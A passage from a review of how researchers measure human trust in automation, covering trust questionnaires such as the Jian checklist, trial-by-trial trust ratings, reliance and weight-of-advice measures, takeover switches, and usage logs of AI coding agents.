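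If so, propensity scores should have predicted trust fairly well in that experiment, but they did not. The model's average parameters put starting trust at about 0.64 out of 1 for Bayesian decision makers and 0.18 for disbelievers, yet the same groups differed by only 0.24 points out of 5 on the propensity questionnaire. Fading cannot explain this, because the gap was there at the start. The questionnaire may have been too general to pick up what people expected of a threat detector, or the instructions and practice trials may have already changed their minds. The model also infers starting trust from ratings given throughout the session, so its estimate may partly reflect what happened later. Researchers could separate these explanations by correlating propensity with trust ratings taken before the practice, after it, and at intervals during the task. If the correlation is weak even before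 the practice, the problem is with the questionnaire, not the passage of time.

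## What do trust ratings given during or after a task measure?

Once people have used a system, researchers can ask about that system instead of machines in general. The answers should reflect learned trust and, if the question comes straight after an event, some situational trust. Research on trust in automation relies heavily on such ratings. Kohn and colleagues, who searched the literature up to June 2020, found that self-report was the most common way to measure trust, and that researchers used scales they had written themselves, often unvalidated, more than any published measure. Most of these scales had a single item, such as "how much do you trust this system?" *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 count by Razin and Feigh in which 12.6 per cent of trust surveys had only one item.

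### The Jian checklist

The most widely used published scale is a 12-item checklist by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury. It appeared in a journal in 2000, but Jian, Bisantz and colleagues had already described its development in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Earlier questionnaires were based on theories of trust, whereas Jian and colleagues wanted to base theirs on how people use the word.

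Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first wrote descriptions of trust and distrust and sorted 138 candidate words by whether they related to trust. After additions and deletions, the team had 96 words. Then 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust, thinking of people, of machines or of neither in particular. Another step had 30 people judge the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of 30 of the words. From these judgments, the team used cluster analysis to form 12 groups of similar words, and wrote a statement for each group. "Sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" all became "The system is reliable".

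This procedure had weaknesses. Only ten of the 30 people judged the pairs with machines in mind, and none of the participants saw the finished statements. The source of the statements is also unclear. The word groups listed beside them match the diagram labelled as trust between people, not the one labelled as trust in machines. The accompanying text makes sense only if the two labels were swapped, so a labelling mistake is the most likely explanation. If the labels are correct, the most popular scale of trust in machines was based on judgements about trust between people.

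Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust, and the other seven express trust or familiarity. As with the propensity questionnaires, the researcher reverses the ratings of the negative statements, here by subtracting each from 8, and then averages all 12 ratings to get a single trust score.

That score combines answers about different things. "I can trust the system" is about trust itself, while "The system is reliable" is about one reason to trust it. "I am familiar with the system" is about neither, since a driver can be familiar with a car she distrusts. In the studies reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, answers about familiarity correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system".

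### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues put trust and distrust on one scale because words that people rated high for trust tended to be rated low for distrust. When people thought of machines, the words' average ratings for trust and distrust correlated at −0.95.

This evidence is about words. In the study, "honesty" suggested trust about as strongly as it ruled out distrust, but nobody rated a machine they had used. The study therefore can't show that a driver who trusts her car more is less wary of it. She might be confident in its lane-keeping but wary of what it does in heavy rain, and so agree with both statements of trust and statements of distrust.

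Researchers who later collected ratings of particular systems have mostly found two factors. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes two studies, each with 270 people, who read about an AI system such as a self-driving car and then completed the checklist. In the first study, the trust and distrust statements formed separate factors, although "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. A two-factor model fitted the second study's data fairly well, though one index of misfit was 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.06. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings from 129 students who had worked with an automated alerting system in flight-simulator experiments, in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. Trust and distrust were only loosely related, and the team concluded that researchers may be wrong to combine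 them into one score.

Walker and colleagues suggest another explanation: people respond differently to negatively framed statements, whatever the statements are about. All the negative statements on the Jian checklist are about distrust and all the positive ones are about trust or familiarity, so factor analysis of the original items cannot separate the two explanations. Adding statements such as "The system is unreliable" and "The system is honest" could help researchers separate them. If answers to "unreliable" were mostly the reverse of answers to "reliable", the content would matter more than the wording. If answers to "unreliable" grouped with answers to "deceptive", the second factor would probably be an effect of wording.

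Until someone settles this, it makes sense to report the trust and distrust scores separately as well as the total. A person who answers 6 to all seven trust statements and 5 to all five distrust statements gets a total of 4.75. So does a person who answers 4 to every trust statement and averages 2.2 on the distrust statements. The first person is confident but wary, while the second has no strong feelings either way, and a designer would want to know which of them is using the system.

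### Scales that come from theory

The psychologist Bonnie Muir started from a theory of trust between romantic partners, in which people first learn to predict each other, then to depend on each other, and finally to have faith in each other in new circumstances. She and Neville Moray applied these ideas to operators of a simulated industrial process. Their questions include how well operators can predict the automation's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with other situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. John Lee and Moray used a four-item version covering predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Kohn and colleagues note that answers about predictability and dependability followed answers about trust so closely that many later researchers kept only the trust item.

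Yang and colleagues gave Muir's items and the Jian checklist to 75 people who had just completed 40 trials of a memory test with an automated aid. They had also rated their trust on a single slider after every trial. The table shows average scores on scales from 0 to 100.

| Automation reliability | Single rating after the last trial | Jian checklist | Muir's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
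| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures put the aids in the right order, but the step from 70 to 80 per cent raised the single rating by 17 points and the other two scores by only 3 or 4. Depending on the measure, a designer could decide that the improvement was or wasn't worth paying for. With only about 25 people in each row, some of this difference is likely to be chance. Still, a score of 55 on one scale shouldn't be treated as equal to 55 on another.

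In 2017, Eric Chancey and colleagues published a newer scale based on the three grounds for trust that Lee and See proposed: performance, process and purpose. They adapted it from a 25-item questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, using items about how reliable the system seems for performance, items about how understandable it is for process, and items about faith for purpose. Internal consistency was very high, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 for the whole scale and at least 0.91 for each of the three parts.

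The match with the theory is looser for process than for performance. Lee and See's "process" concerns whether the system works in an appropriate way, not whether the user understands it. A driver may understand that her car steers by painted lines and therefore trust it less where the lines are worn.

Yamani and colleagues found only a weak association between the Chancey scale and the Jian checklist. The trust half of the checklist predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, with small to medium effects, but the distrust half predicted none of them. The two scales also led to different conclusions within single experiments. In one, people with three simultaneous tasks scored higher on the Jian checklist than people with two, but about the same on the Chancey scale. In another, a harder task lowered Chancey scores but left Jian scores unchanged. The alerting system was the same in all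 these experiments, so at least some of the ratings changed with workload rather than with the automation. The participants were students and the automation was simple, so the two scales may agree better elsewhere, but a finding that trust fell is still incomplete unless the researcher names the scale.

### A three-item version

Long scales are impractical during a task. At five seconds a statement, the Jian checklist takes a minute, so completing it after each of 40 trials would add 40 minutes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore introduces the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS), which uses the three checklist statements whose answers agreed best with the rest of the checklist and with people's stated intention to use the system. The statements are about the respondent's confidence in the system, the system's reliability and whether the respondent can trust it.

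Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, tested the short scale. Participants read about an AI assistant that recommends phone plans. In the first study, its last recommendation had been either a good plan or one with poor reception and too little data. In the second, it had either ranked plans fairly or put sponsored ones at the top without disclosing this. Some participants then completed the full checklist, and others completed the three-item scale. Cohen's d in the table is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

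| What varied | Scale | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short scale separated good from bad assistants at least as well as the full checklist. The incompetent assistant scored noticeably higher on the full checklist (3.45) than on the short scale (2.66), probably because people can think an assistant is useless without thinking it deceptive or harmful, and their low distrust raises the total. When the assistant was underhanded, the gap between the two scales shrank to about a quarter of a point, which fits this explanation.

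The three-item scale had an alpha of 0.97 in both studies. By the formula for alpha, this implies that the items correlated with one another at about 0.92, so people treated them as nearly the same question. High internal consistency is evidence of measurement reliability. Offering it as evidence of construct validity is a common mistake, because three versions of a misleading question would agree just as well.

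Better evidence for validity is that scores changed when the assistant's trustworthiness did, though these were easy tests because the good and bad assistants were so different. Scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendations, but those questions came straight after the trust questions and concerned an imaginary assistant. The team acknowledges that the scale still needs testing against real behaviour. The scale was designed for people to complete repeatedly while working with a system, but no one in these studies used it that way.

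### How trust moves after successes and failures

Some researchers make ratings more sensitive to the moment by rewording the items. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* presents a questionnaire about trust in a particular driving situation. People scored differently after watching a video in which the automation nearly failed than after videos without a failure, and the scores could be distinguished from general trust in automation.

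The more common approach is to ask a short question many times. In Yang and colleagues' memory test, participants looked at 150 pictures and later chose which of two pictures they had seen before. On each of the 40 trials, they gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and found out whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". Subtracting each rating from the next gives 39 changes per person. The table shows the average change, in points out of 100, for the six combinations that occurred often enough to analyse.

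| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In a simple average of the rows, a correct recommendation raised trust by about 1.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 4.3. People therefore needed almost three successes to make up for one failure, and trust would have held steady with an aid that was right about 73 per cent of the time. Earlier experiments found a similar imbalance when failures were rare. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on only two of 50 trials, and trust rose gently before dropping sharply after each fault. Yang and colleagues showed that failures still affect trust more than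 successes do when an aid makes as many as 12 mistakes in 40 trials. The ends of the slider may exaggerate the difference a little, since someone already at 95 can gain only 5 points but can lose 95.

The ratings varied with what participants did with the aid's advice, as well as with whether the aid was right. In the fourth and sixth rows of the table, the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong. Trust fell by 3.7 points when participants ignored the bad advice and by 5.0 when they followed it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same mistake in both cases and only the result differed. Alternatively, people may have followed the advice on trials when they already trusted the aid more, so their trust had further to fall. Correct advice also raised trust more when it corrected a participant's mistake (+1.9) than when the participant had been right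 all along (+1.2).

The last in a series of trust ratings can be a poor summary of the whole series. Suppose one driver rates her trust at 80 after each of four trips and at 40 after a fifth, while another gives 40 every time. A questionnaire at the end would show no difference between them. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal to use the area under the trust curve instead. Researchers plot the ratings in order, join them with straight lines and measure the area beneath. Dividing by the number of intervals gives an average height, which is 75 for the first driver and 40 for the second. Researchers can compare this average with the automation's reliability over the same period to judge how well trust is calibrated.

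The area does not depend on the order of the ratings, however. Ratings of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 have the same area as the same ratings in reverse, although the first driver's trust is rising and the second's is falling. The area is best reported with the final rating or the slope.

An even quicker method is to ask people only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last report. This barely interrupts the task, but it doesn't record the size of each change. Three rises and one fall would be a net gain if all the changes were equal, but a net loss if the changes were like those in the memory test and the fall was larger than average.

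### Ratings at a moment of the user's choosing

Dekarske and colleagues let participants rate their trust whenever they liked, using a slider that stayed on the screen. In their experiment, 65 students directed a simulated robot arm on a space station as it moved coloured blocks to a rack. One control program, Gamma, always put the block in the right place, and another, Echo, misplaced it half the time. Each student completed ten trials of four blocks, with one of the two programs chosen at random for each trial.

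Students moved the slider during 556 of 2,061 block placements (27 per cent). When they moved it, the average change was −14.7 points out of 100 with Echo and +16.3 with Gamma. These changes are much larger than those in the memory test, but the two methods aren't comparable. Students who noticed no change had no reason to touch the slider, so small changes are largely missing. If we count every placement without a rating as no change, and assume that each program handled about half of the placements, the averages shrink to around −4 and +4. The slider also kept its position when the program changed. Some of the large movements must therefore have been students switching between their ratings of Echo and Gamma without changing their opinion of either.

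Once the robot had put a block down, students were about seven times as likely to adjust the slider at any given moment as they were before (calculated from the published model), and about ten times as likely for the last block in a trial. In a questionnaire afterwards, 85 per cent of responses mentioned accuracy or block placement as a reason for changing trust. So most students seem to have used the slider to rate the robot's performance, as the researchers hoped. But one participant moved it to see whether the robot would react, and another was unsure what "trust" meant.

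The weakness of this method is that a student who left the slider alone may have had steady trust or may have been too busy to think about rating it. The latter is most likely in demanding moments, which are often the ones researchers care about. Prompts would fill the gaps, but Dekarske and colleagues avoided them because a prompt might make people rate their trust when asked instead of when they felt it change.

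### Item order and unequal intervals

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, tested whether the Jian checklist itself biases people's answers. They found that the order of the statements pushes scores upwards. All five distrust statements come first, and someone who has just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded or harmful may feel that she ought to call it dependable.

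Researchers can randomize the order of the statements so that no single order affects everyone. A bias that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers compare two systems using the same order, but not when they want to know whether people trust a single system too much.

A different criticism, by Wei, Bolton and Humphrey, is that researchers treat ordinal scores as though the intervals between them were equal. An answer of 6 expresses more trust than an answer of 5, but nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Assuming equal steps can reverse a result. Suppose two people who used system A answer 1 and 7, and two who used system B answer 4 and 5. The averages are 4 and 4.5, so people seem to trust B more. But if the top answer should count as 10 instead of 7, the order of the answers stays the same while the averages become 5.5 and 4.5,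 which puts A ahead.

Yang and colleagues' finding that trust rises after correct recommendations and falls after wrong ones depends mainly on the direction of change, so this criticism affects it little. But the claim that a failure counts for almost three times as much as a success holds only if a point lost at 80 equals a point gained at 50, which a slider labeled only at its two ends does not guarantee. Researchers can avoid this assumption by comparing medians or using statistical models for ordered categories. They can also check whether their result holds under several plausible spacings of the answers.

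### Interruption and the effect of being asked

Rating trust during a task takes attention away from it. Kohn and colleagues point out that pausing to answer can change the task and make people perform worse. A driver who has to rate her trust in the middle of a difficult junction will either answer carelessly or drive worse, and driving worse could affect her trust. Waiting until the end avoids the interruption but makes the rating depend on memory. Walker and colleagues recommend repeated measurement for following how trust develops, but advise against one-item ratings unless there is no alternative. Both recommendations are hard to follow in any fast task, because asking several questions each time makes the interruptions longer. As a compromise, Kohn and colleagues suggest taking a short question from a longer scale that researchers have already validated.

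Asking people to rate their trust may also change it. Participants in the memory test rated the aid about every 13 seconds, just after learning whether their final answer was right. Many of them might otherwise have thought little about the aid between trials. The repeated question may have encouraged them to keep track of the aid's performance, or made them think their trust should be changing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to rate their trust after every trial and others to rate it only once, at the end. If the final ratings differed between the groups, or if one group followed the aid's advice more often, the repeated questions would have changed trust.

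## What does automation use over a whole session show?

Logging when people use an automated system doesn't interrupt their work, whereas asking them to rate their trust does. Researchers can record a whole session and later work out how long a person used the automation, how often she turned it on or off, and how well the task went. It is harder to tell how much she trusted it, because people have other reasons to use automation or leave it off.

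### What researchers calculate from a session

Three of the measures in the table suit automation that runs continuously, such as lane-keeping. Agreement and weight of advice suit automation that only makes recommendations, and a task score is available in almost any experiment.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Time with the automation engaged, divided by the time it was available | When and how often the person switched |
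| Number of switches | Count of times the person turned the automation on or off | How long each period lasted |
| Length of each period of use | Engaged time divided by the number of periods | Whether one long period hides several short ones |
| Agreement with advice | Share of final decisions that match the recommendation | Whether the person would have decided the same anyway |
| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moves towards the recommendation | Why the person moved it |
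| Task score | Points, accuracy or amount of work done | How much the person and the automation each contributed |

In research on alarms, "compliance" means responding when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" means taking no action when it is silent. A nurse who hurries to every alarm from a heart monitor, and doesn't check on the patient otherwise, shows a lot of both. The two can change separately. Frequent false alarms give her a reason to respond more slowly, while missed emergencies give her a reason to check on the patient even when the monitor is silent. A reliance score from an alarm study therefore isn't comparable with the share of a drive that someone spent with lane-keeping on.

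### Reliance as a running share

Reliance up to time t is

R(t) = total time with the automation engaged up to t / t

Suppose a driver has the automation on from 50 to 200 seconds and again from 300 to 450 seconds. By 600 seconds she has used it for 300 seconds, so her reliance, R(600), is 0.5. Another driver who turns it on for ten 30-second periods in the same 600 seconds also has a reliance of 0.5. The second driver might be using the automation only on easy stretches of road, or she might keep changing her mind about it. The number of switches and the length of each period would at least show that the two drivers behaved differently.

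The running share also responds more slowly as a session goes on. If R is 0.5 after one minute and the driver then steers for ten seconds, it drops to 30/70, or 0.43. If R is 0.5 after ten minutes, the same ten seconds lower it only to 300/610, or 0.49. The line may therefore flatten late in a session only because t has become large. Calculating reliance over the most recent minute avoids this problem but produces a noisier line.

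### Reliance in a simulated convoy

Researchers used the running share in a 2022 analysis of 16 people driving in a simulated convoy. Each driver had to stay in lane and keep a safe distance behind a lead car, despite wind gusts, other traffic and pedestrians who sometimes stepped into the road. One type of automation controlled only speed, and the other also kept the car in its lane. Each type had a high-reliability and a low-reliability version, and drivers could turn it on or off at any time. They also drove one trial without automation.

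Everyone started each trial with 500 points. They lost 2 points for straying from the lane or the correct distance, 50 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. They earned up to 100 for completing the circuit. The scoring follows *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations* (Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2016), a study of behaviour that may reflect operators' trust.

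By the end of a trial, average reliance was 0.77 for reliable speed control and 0.68 for reliable full automation, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for the less reliable versions. Reliability therefore changed reliance by about 0.35, and the type of automation changed it by about 0.1. This is some evidence that reliance reflects trust, because reliance changed when trust should have changed.

For roughly the first 50 seconds, operators used the less reliable versions slightly more than the reliable ones. After that, use of the versions diverged. Operators seem to have tried the automation before judging it, and to have needed most of a minute to notice how well it worked. A researcher who stopped recording after 45 seconds would have concluded that reliability didn't affect use.

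The analysis also compared operators by skill. Two people scored below 300 points in all five trials, three scored above 400 in all five, and the other 11 formed a middle group. The table gives each group's average reliance at the end of a trial.

| Group | Speed, high reliability | Speed, low reliability | Full, high reliability | Full, low reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-performing (2 people) | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
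| Middle (11 people) | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| High-performing (3 people) | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

High performers used speed control heavily and mostly avoided the unreliable full automation, which low performers kept on more than half the time. In three of the four conditions, high performers also switched more often and used the automation for shorter periods. The researchers suggested low performers may have relied on the automation inappropriately.

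These groups are too small to support strong conclusions. Five people can be divided into a pair and a trio in only ten ways, so both low performers would switch less than all three high performers one time in ten by chance. The analysis reported p-values as low as 0.001, but these depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed that can't be checked with five people. *Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2021) had described a similar contrast between the two best and two worst drivers in a simulated driving study. The two analyses probably drew on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

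It is also unclear whether the low performers made a mistake. They scored below 300 points even in the trial without automation, so they may have been right to think that poor automation drove no worse than they did. To find out, the researchers would have needed to know how many points each operator would have lost with the automation always on.

### Taking advice

A person can often agree with an aid's advice by coincidence. Suppose each answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and they make their mistakes independently. They will give the same answer to 68 per cent of the questions (64 per cent when both are right and 4 per cent when both are wrong), even if the person never looks at the aid. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for an answer before showing the advice, as Yang and colleagues did in their memory test, and then counting how often people change their answers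 when the aid disagrees.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 50, sees a recommendation of 56 and changes her estimate to 53, the weight is 3/6, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display. On most trials, participants saw a computer's recommendation and then gave a second estimate. They learned the correct answer after each trial. The recommendations were accurate at first, became much worse for 20 trials and then recovered. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

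| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of advice | Error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

People gave the advice less weight when it got worse, and that weight did not fully recover afterwards. Practice might explain part of this, since their first estimates improved. But their second estimates were worse at the end than at the beginning, so they had become more reluctant to take advice than their greater skill justified.

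We can also use the errors to judge whether participants gave the advice too much or too little weight. In the first phase, they would have halved their error by copying the advice. If their errors were independent of the computer's and roughly normally distributed, the best weight would have been about 0.95 for accurate advice and 0.29 for poor advice (calculated from the published averages). So on average they gave good advice far too little weight and poor advice about the right amount.

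Like total reliance, an average weight can hide different strategies. Someone who ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and adopts it completely the other 30 per cent has an average of 0.3, although she never compromises. The formula is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two differ by half a point, a one-point slip of the mouse produces a weight of 2 or −2. In this experiment, 26 per cent of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually set such values to 0 or 1, which here made it falsely appear that many people had ignored the advice or copied it exactly. Love and colleagues suggest plotting how far each person moved from their first estimate against how far the advice was from it, and using the slope of the line instead of the average weight.

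### Why people use automation they distrust, or avoid automation they trust

People decide whether to use automation by comparing its ability with their own. A driver who thinks her car handles 80 per cent of junctions well, and that she handles 90 per cent well, will drive herself. Her brother may trust the same car less but use it more, because he thinks it handles 60 per cent of junctions well and he handles only 50 per cent.

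Effort also affects how much people use automation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a person's behalf. When asked when they worked without an agent, 59 per cent chose tasks that would be faster or easier to do themselves, 51 per cent mentioned wanting to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38 per cent mentioned tasks where guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work. Developers could give any of these reasons for not using an agent they trusted completely.

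Checking an agent's work also takes time, so someone who only half trusts the agent may still use it for work they can check at a glance, and avoid it where checking would take longer than doing the task. A record of use doesn't show how much checking went on. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers could do other work while an agent in the code editor Cursor was running, but they watched it live for 84 per cent of their requests. They also reviewed its changes or explanations after 75 per cent of its responses. A researcher who saw only a log of their heavy use could easily mistake it for complete trust.

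Instructions can determine how much people use automation, regardless of trust. If an employer requires lorry drivers to leave lane-keeping on, their reliance will be close to 1 even if they distrust it. An experimenter who says "please try the automation" has a similar but weaker effect.

Sometimes people make too few choices in a session to give a reliable score. Over ten choices, someone who tends to use an aid 70 per cent of the time will typically use it five to nine times by chance alone. Two people with the same tendency could easily score 0.5 and 0.9.

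Use may still be related to trust. In their 2023 review, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that the two are more closely linked when a situation is new and the automation is complex, perhaps because people then have little besides trust to help them decide whether to use it.

### Performance and calibration

A task score combines the person's skill with the automation's. If using the automation has nothing to do with how hard each case is,

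expected accuracy = R × a + (1 − R) × h

where R is the share of cases given to the automation, a is the automation's accuracy and h is the person's. With a = 0.9, h = 0.7 and R = 0.5, the expected accuracy is 0.8. Someone who never touches the automation but is right 80 per cent of the time does equally well. To separate the two, researchers need to test the person without the automation and the automation without the person.

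Logs from ordinary work rarely include such tests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Sessions by people who appeared to be novices at the task ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with intermediate or greater expertise. The comparison accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. So the same product can look twice as good in the hands of people who know the subject. (An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, however, and a session that went well may have made the user seem more expert.)

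The formula also shows why a person's rate of reliance shouldn't just match the automation's reliability. Suppose an aid is right 70 per cent of the time, a person is right 60 per cent of the time, and she can't tell in advance which cases the aid will get wrong. She would be right 67 per cent of the time if she used the aid for 70 per cent of cases, and 70 per cent of the time if she used it for all of them. It is more useful to compare the automation's accuracy with the person's own, under the conditions in which she made the choice.

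In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants flew a simulated drone and, at each checkpoint, either let it look for potholes or inspected a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent once a storm began, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. People who inspected the photographs themselves were right about 81 per cent of the time before the storm and 86 per cent during it. It was therefore best to use the drone in good weather and inspect the photographs oneself during the storm.

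One group received no warnings when they kept choosing the drone in the storm. These 28 people inspected 15 per cent of photographs themselves in good weather and 22 per cent in bad, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" when they over-used the drone. Their share of manual inspections rose from 17 to 63 per cent.

Okamura and Yamada conclude that the unwarned participants trusted the drone too much. That is plausible, but participants had a time limit and may have used the drone to save time, since an inspection was expected to take 10 seconds by drone and 15 by hand. The limit didn't force them to keep using it, because by the planned timings someone who used the drone until the storm could still have inspected 14 of the remaining 16 checkpoints by hand. However, participants may not have worked this out. The warning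 may have corrected people's trust, or they may have treated it as an instruction. Asking them to estimate the drone's accuracy before and after the warning would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Logs of AI coding agents

Coding agents now produce far larger records of use than any laboratory. A developer can approve an agent's actions one at a time, let it act without asking, or interrupt it while it works. Approving a request is compliance, because the agent asked first, while letting it act without asking is closer to delegation.

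Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) to about 9 per cent. If automatic approval is taken as a sign of trust and interruption as a sign of distrust, the two measures give opposite results for experienced users.

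More likely, they supervised it differently. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn approval off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Many interruptions also had little to do with distrust. In about 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7 per cent, the user had enough help to continue alone.

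The rise in automatic approval is ambiguous too. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. The figures also covered only people who had signed up since September 2025. Reaching 750 sessions by the following February would take about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from casual users from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise came from individuals changing their behavior.

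Counting only interruptions misses most of the ways users supervise a coding agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of turns. These developers may be more attentive than most because they knew others could read their sessions.

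Approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing what people were approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed. A 97 per cent approval rate would be about right if 97 per cent of the actions were harmless. To test whether people would refuse a harmful one, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, and the refusal rate was lower among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, and the company was using the result to promote an automatic alternative. Even so, the experiment includes a request that was definitely wrong to approve, which the usage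 log does not.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents, but they lacked such a case. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from people's first reviews to their last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

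Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents' code deserved approval, they had too much to review, or they had got into the habit of approving without looking closely. They favour habit, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But reviewers write comments mainly when they find problems, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Without a measure of the code's quality, these data can't distinguish well-founded trust from inattention.

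Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 56 per cent where they shared the writing. This could mean that the agent's work was better or that developers examined it less. An automated scan found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, and 0.15 where the writing was shared. Developers therefore kept more of the code that had more security problems, which is more consistent with less scrutiny than with better work. However, the two kinds of session may have involved different tasks, and security is only one aspect of quality.

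Developers who check code carefully may not check everything else. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, which was not significantly different. A researcher who judged scrutiny only by code review would therefore misjudge many of these developers.

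Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check, not the user, reviews each action. Use of that mode will rise whether or not trust does. Who turns it off, and how soon, may now be a better indicator of trust than the share of users who leave it on.

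## What does a switch to manual control show?

A switch to manual control seems to be a good behavioural measure of situational trust because it happens at a particular moment, often just after something has changed, whereas a session score averages over many minutes. For the driver who took over the steering in heavy rain, the record would include the exact second of her decision but not her reason.

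### Voluntary switches, requests and forced handovers

A simple log shows that lane-keeping switched from on to off, but not why. In a voluntary switch, the driver turns it off although it could have kept working. In a requested switch, the car sounds a chime to prompt her to take over, and she does. In a forced handover, the system shuts itself off, perhaps because a camera has failed, and she has to steer regardless of her opinion of the system. Only the voluntary switch is a free choice, so only it fits Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 definition of automation use as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation.

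A driver who takes over when the car requests it is complying with the system. This may even be a sign of trust, since a driver who trusts her car has reason to believe its warnings. If researchers count requested switches as distrust, a system that often requests a takeover as a precaution will seem less trusted than a dangerous one that never does.

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), participants supervised a mobile robot with an arm while also tracking targets, and rated their trust after each trial. In a model fitted to these ratings, the robot's requests for help could repair and increase trust, whereas people's interruptions lowered it. The interruptions may not have caused the drop, because someone who interrupts a robot may already be losing trust for reasons not included in the model.

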